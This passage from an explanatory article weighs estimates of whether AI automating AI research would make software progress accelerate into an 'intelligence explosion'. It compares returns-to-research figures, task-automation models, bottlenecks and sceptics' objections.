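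We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing that year on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

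### When better AI does more of the research

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of AI labour. But more efficient software lets the same chips do more research, which can improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is constant and λ = 1. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips do twice as much research. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because improvements get harder to find. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

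| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last until the software reaches some limit that the model leaves out. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down, but progress can still be fast for years. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take around three years with r = 1.2 and around 12 years with r = 0.8.

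Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. They argue that if AI could do all AI research, it might produce far more advanced systems within months on the same chips.

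Tadepalli compares this estimate with others by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
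| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI systems in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Chips had an r of about 5, so r can be well above 1 in some fields. But people produced that progress with growing budgets and new equipment, whereas the loop here has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

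The estimates for software have the same problem, because AI companies' computing power grew along with their staff. If the additional chips produced part of the progress, r overstates what labour alone can do. Suppose labour and chips combine as in the formula, with powers of 0.7 and 0.3. With a fixed number of chips, an r of 1.2 is effectively 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and the loop fades. An r of 1.89 is effectively 1.3, which is still enough to sustain the loop. If labour's power were only one third, an r of 1.89 would effectively be 0.63, which is too low to sustain it.

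### What if AI can't yet do every task?

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can do all AI research. Tadepalli instead models a period in which AI takes over more and more of the tasks but people always keep some. AI systems then have to improve fast enough in two ways. They have to become more efficient, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. They also have to learn to do more kinds of task, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Benjamin Jones's model.

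Tadepalli measured the second kind of progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He used METR's tasks to estimate how research work is distributed across tasks of different lengths. By that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

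Efficiency and the range of tasks each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. He assumes that tasks can replace one another slightly more easily than θ = −1 implies, but using θ = −1 would only lower the 3.45 to about 2.7. Progress could therefore accelerate even with bottlenecks as strong as Benjamin Jones expects, provided that the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

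Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49 percent of these draws, both figures exceeded 1, though he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion followed in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

The estimate of 3.45 for the range of tasks is less reliable than its precision suggests. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals, and the calculation assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. An AI system that can complete a month-long programming task may still be unable to decide which program is worth writing. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which most of the researchers Forethought interviewed considered the main bottleneck.

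### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each improvement in AI would have to raise researchers' productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both recently been roughly tripling each year.

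In their data, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency goes with about 6.5 more points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 percent per point, less than the 15 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself.

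Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent to productivity. But recent growth may have been faster than the 16-point average. If productivity rose 1.3-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent figure would be about 15 percent per point, which is at the threshold.

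Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Fast progress alone wouldn't show that the feedback has passed the threshold, since companies are also adding people and chips. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback can also pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

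### Growth outside AI software

These estimates hold the number of chips constant, but AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, and AI can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one area of research speed up research in others, and economic growth pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

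In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields. Growth became infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. Bottlenecks did not prevent this acceleration as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

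Obstacles outside the laboratory could slow this wider loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even if some fields advance much faster, Benjamin Jones expects the slowest-moving parts of the economy to hold back overall growth, much as the slowest tasks hold back a research project.

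### What the modellers and the sceptics disagree about

Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research and expects a large step forward in 2026. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive, because friction reduces the gain from each round of improvement. He disagrees with Eth and Davidson partly about whether AI will ever do the whole job. They start with a system that can replace every remote research worker at an AI company, while he expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments to remain the final bottlenecks. If he is right, people keep the most important tasks and Benjamin Jones's ceilings apply.

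He also doubts that users will find a model more useful just because agents have lowered its loss. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a different skill from improving one number. When he was a student, between 2017 and 2022, there was great enthusiasm for AutoML, a set of tools that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Today's agents can do far more than those tools could, so this is weak evidence about them. His doubt also applies to r, which counts doublings of efficiency on fixed tests. Useful results could grow more slowly than that efficiency.

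Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar. In one of their models, AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. In another, AI improves only one of two processes that a system needs. If each process initially uses half of the computation, eliminating almost all of the computation for one only doubles overall efficiency, so the acceleration is brief. The apple-picking model gives another reason why agents' progress might soon stop.

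Another disagreement is whether better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson argue that they do, so a fixed number of chips could run more and more experiments. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers always need experiments close to the size of the best current models. If a company uses every gain in efficiency to train a better model, the experiments it needs grow at the same rate, and it can run no more of them than before.

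Some evidence supports the sceptics. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale, and the rest depended on training larger models. If companies could no longer increase computing power, software might therefore improve far more slowly than it has in the past. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for other improvements.

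An experiment suggested by Cunningham and colleagues could help settle this. AI companies would give randomly chosen teams more research labour or more computing power and compare their progress. Adding AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. If teams with ten times as many agents but the same computing power hardly progressed any faster, the estimates of r above 1 would be a poor reason to expect an explosion, because they come from years in which companies kept adding computing power.
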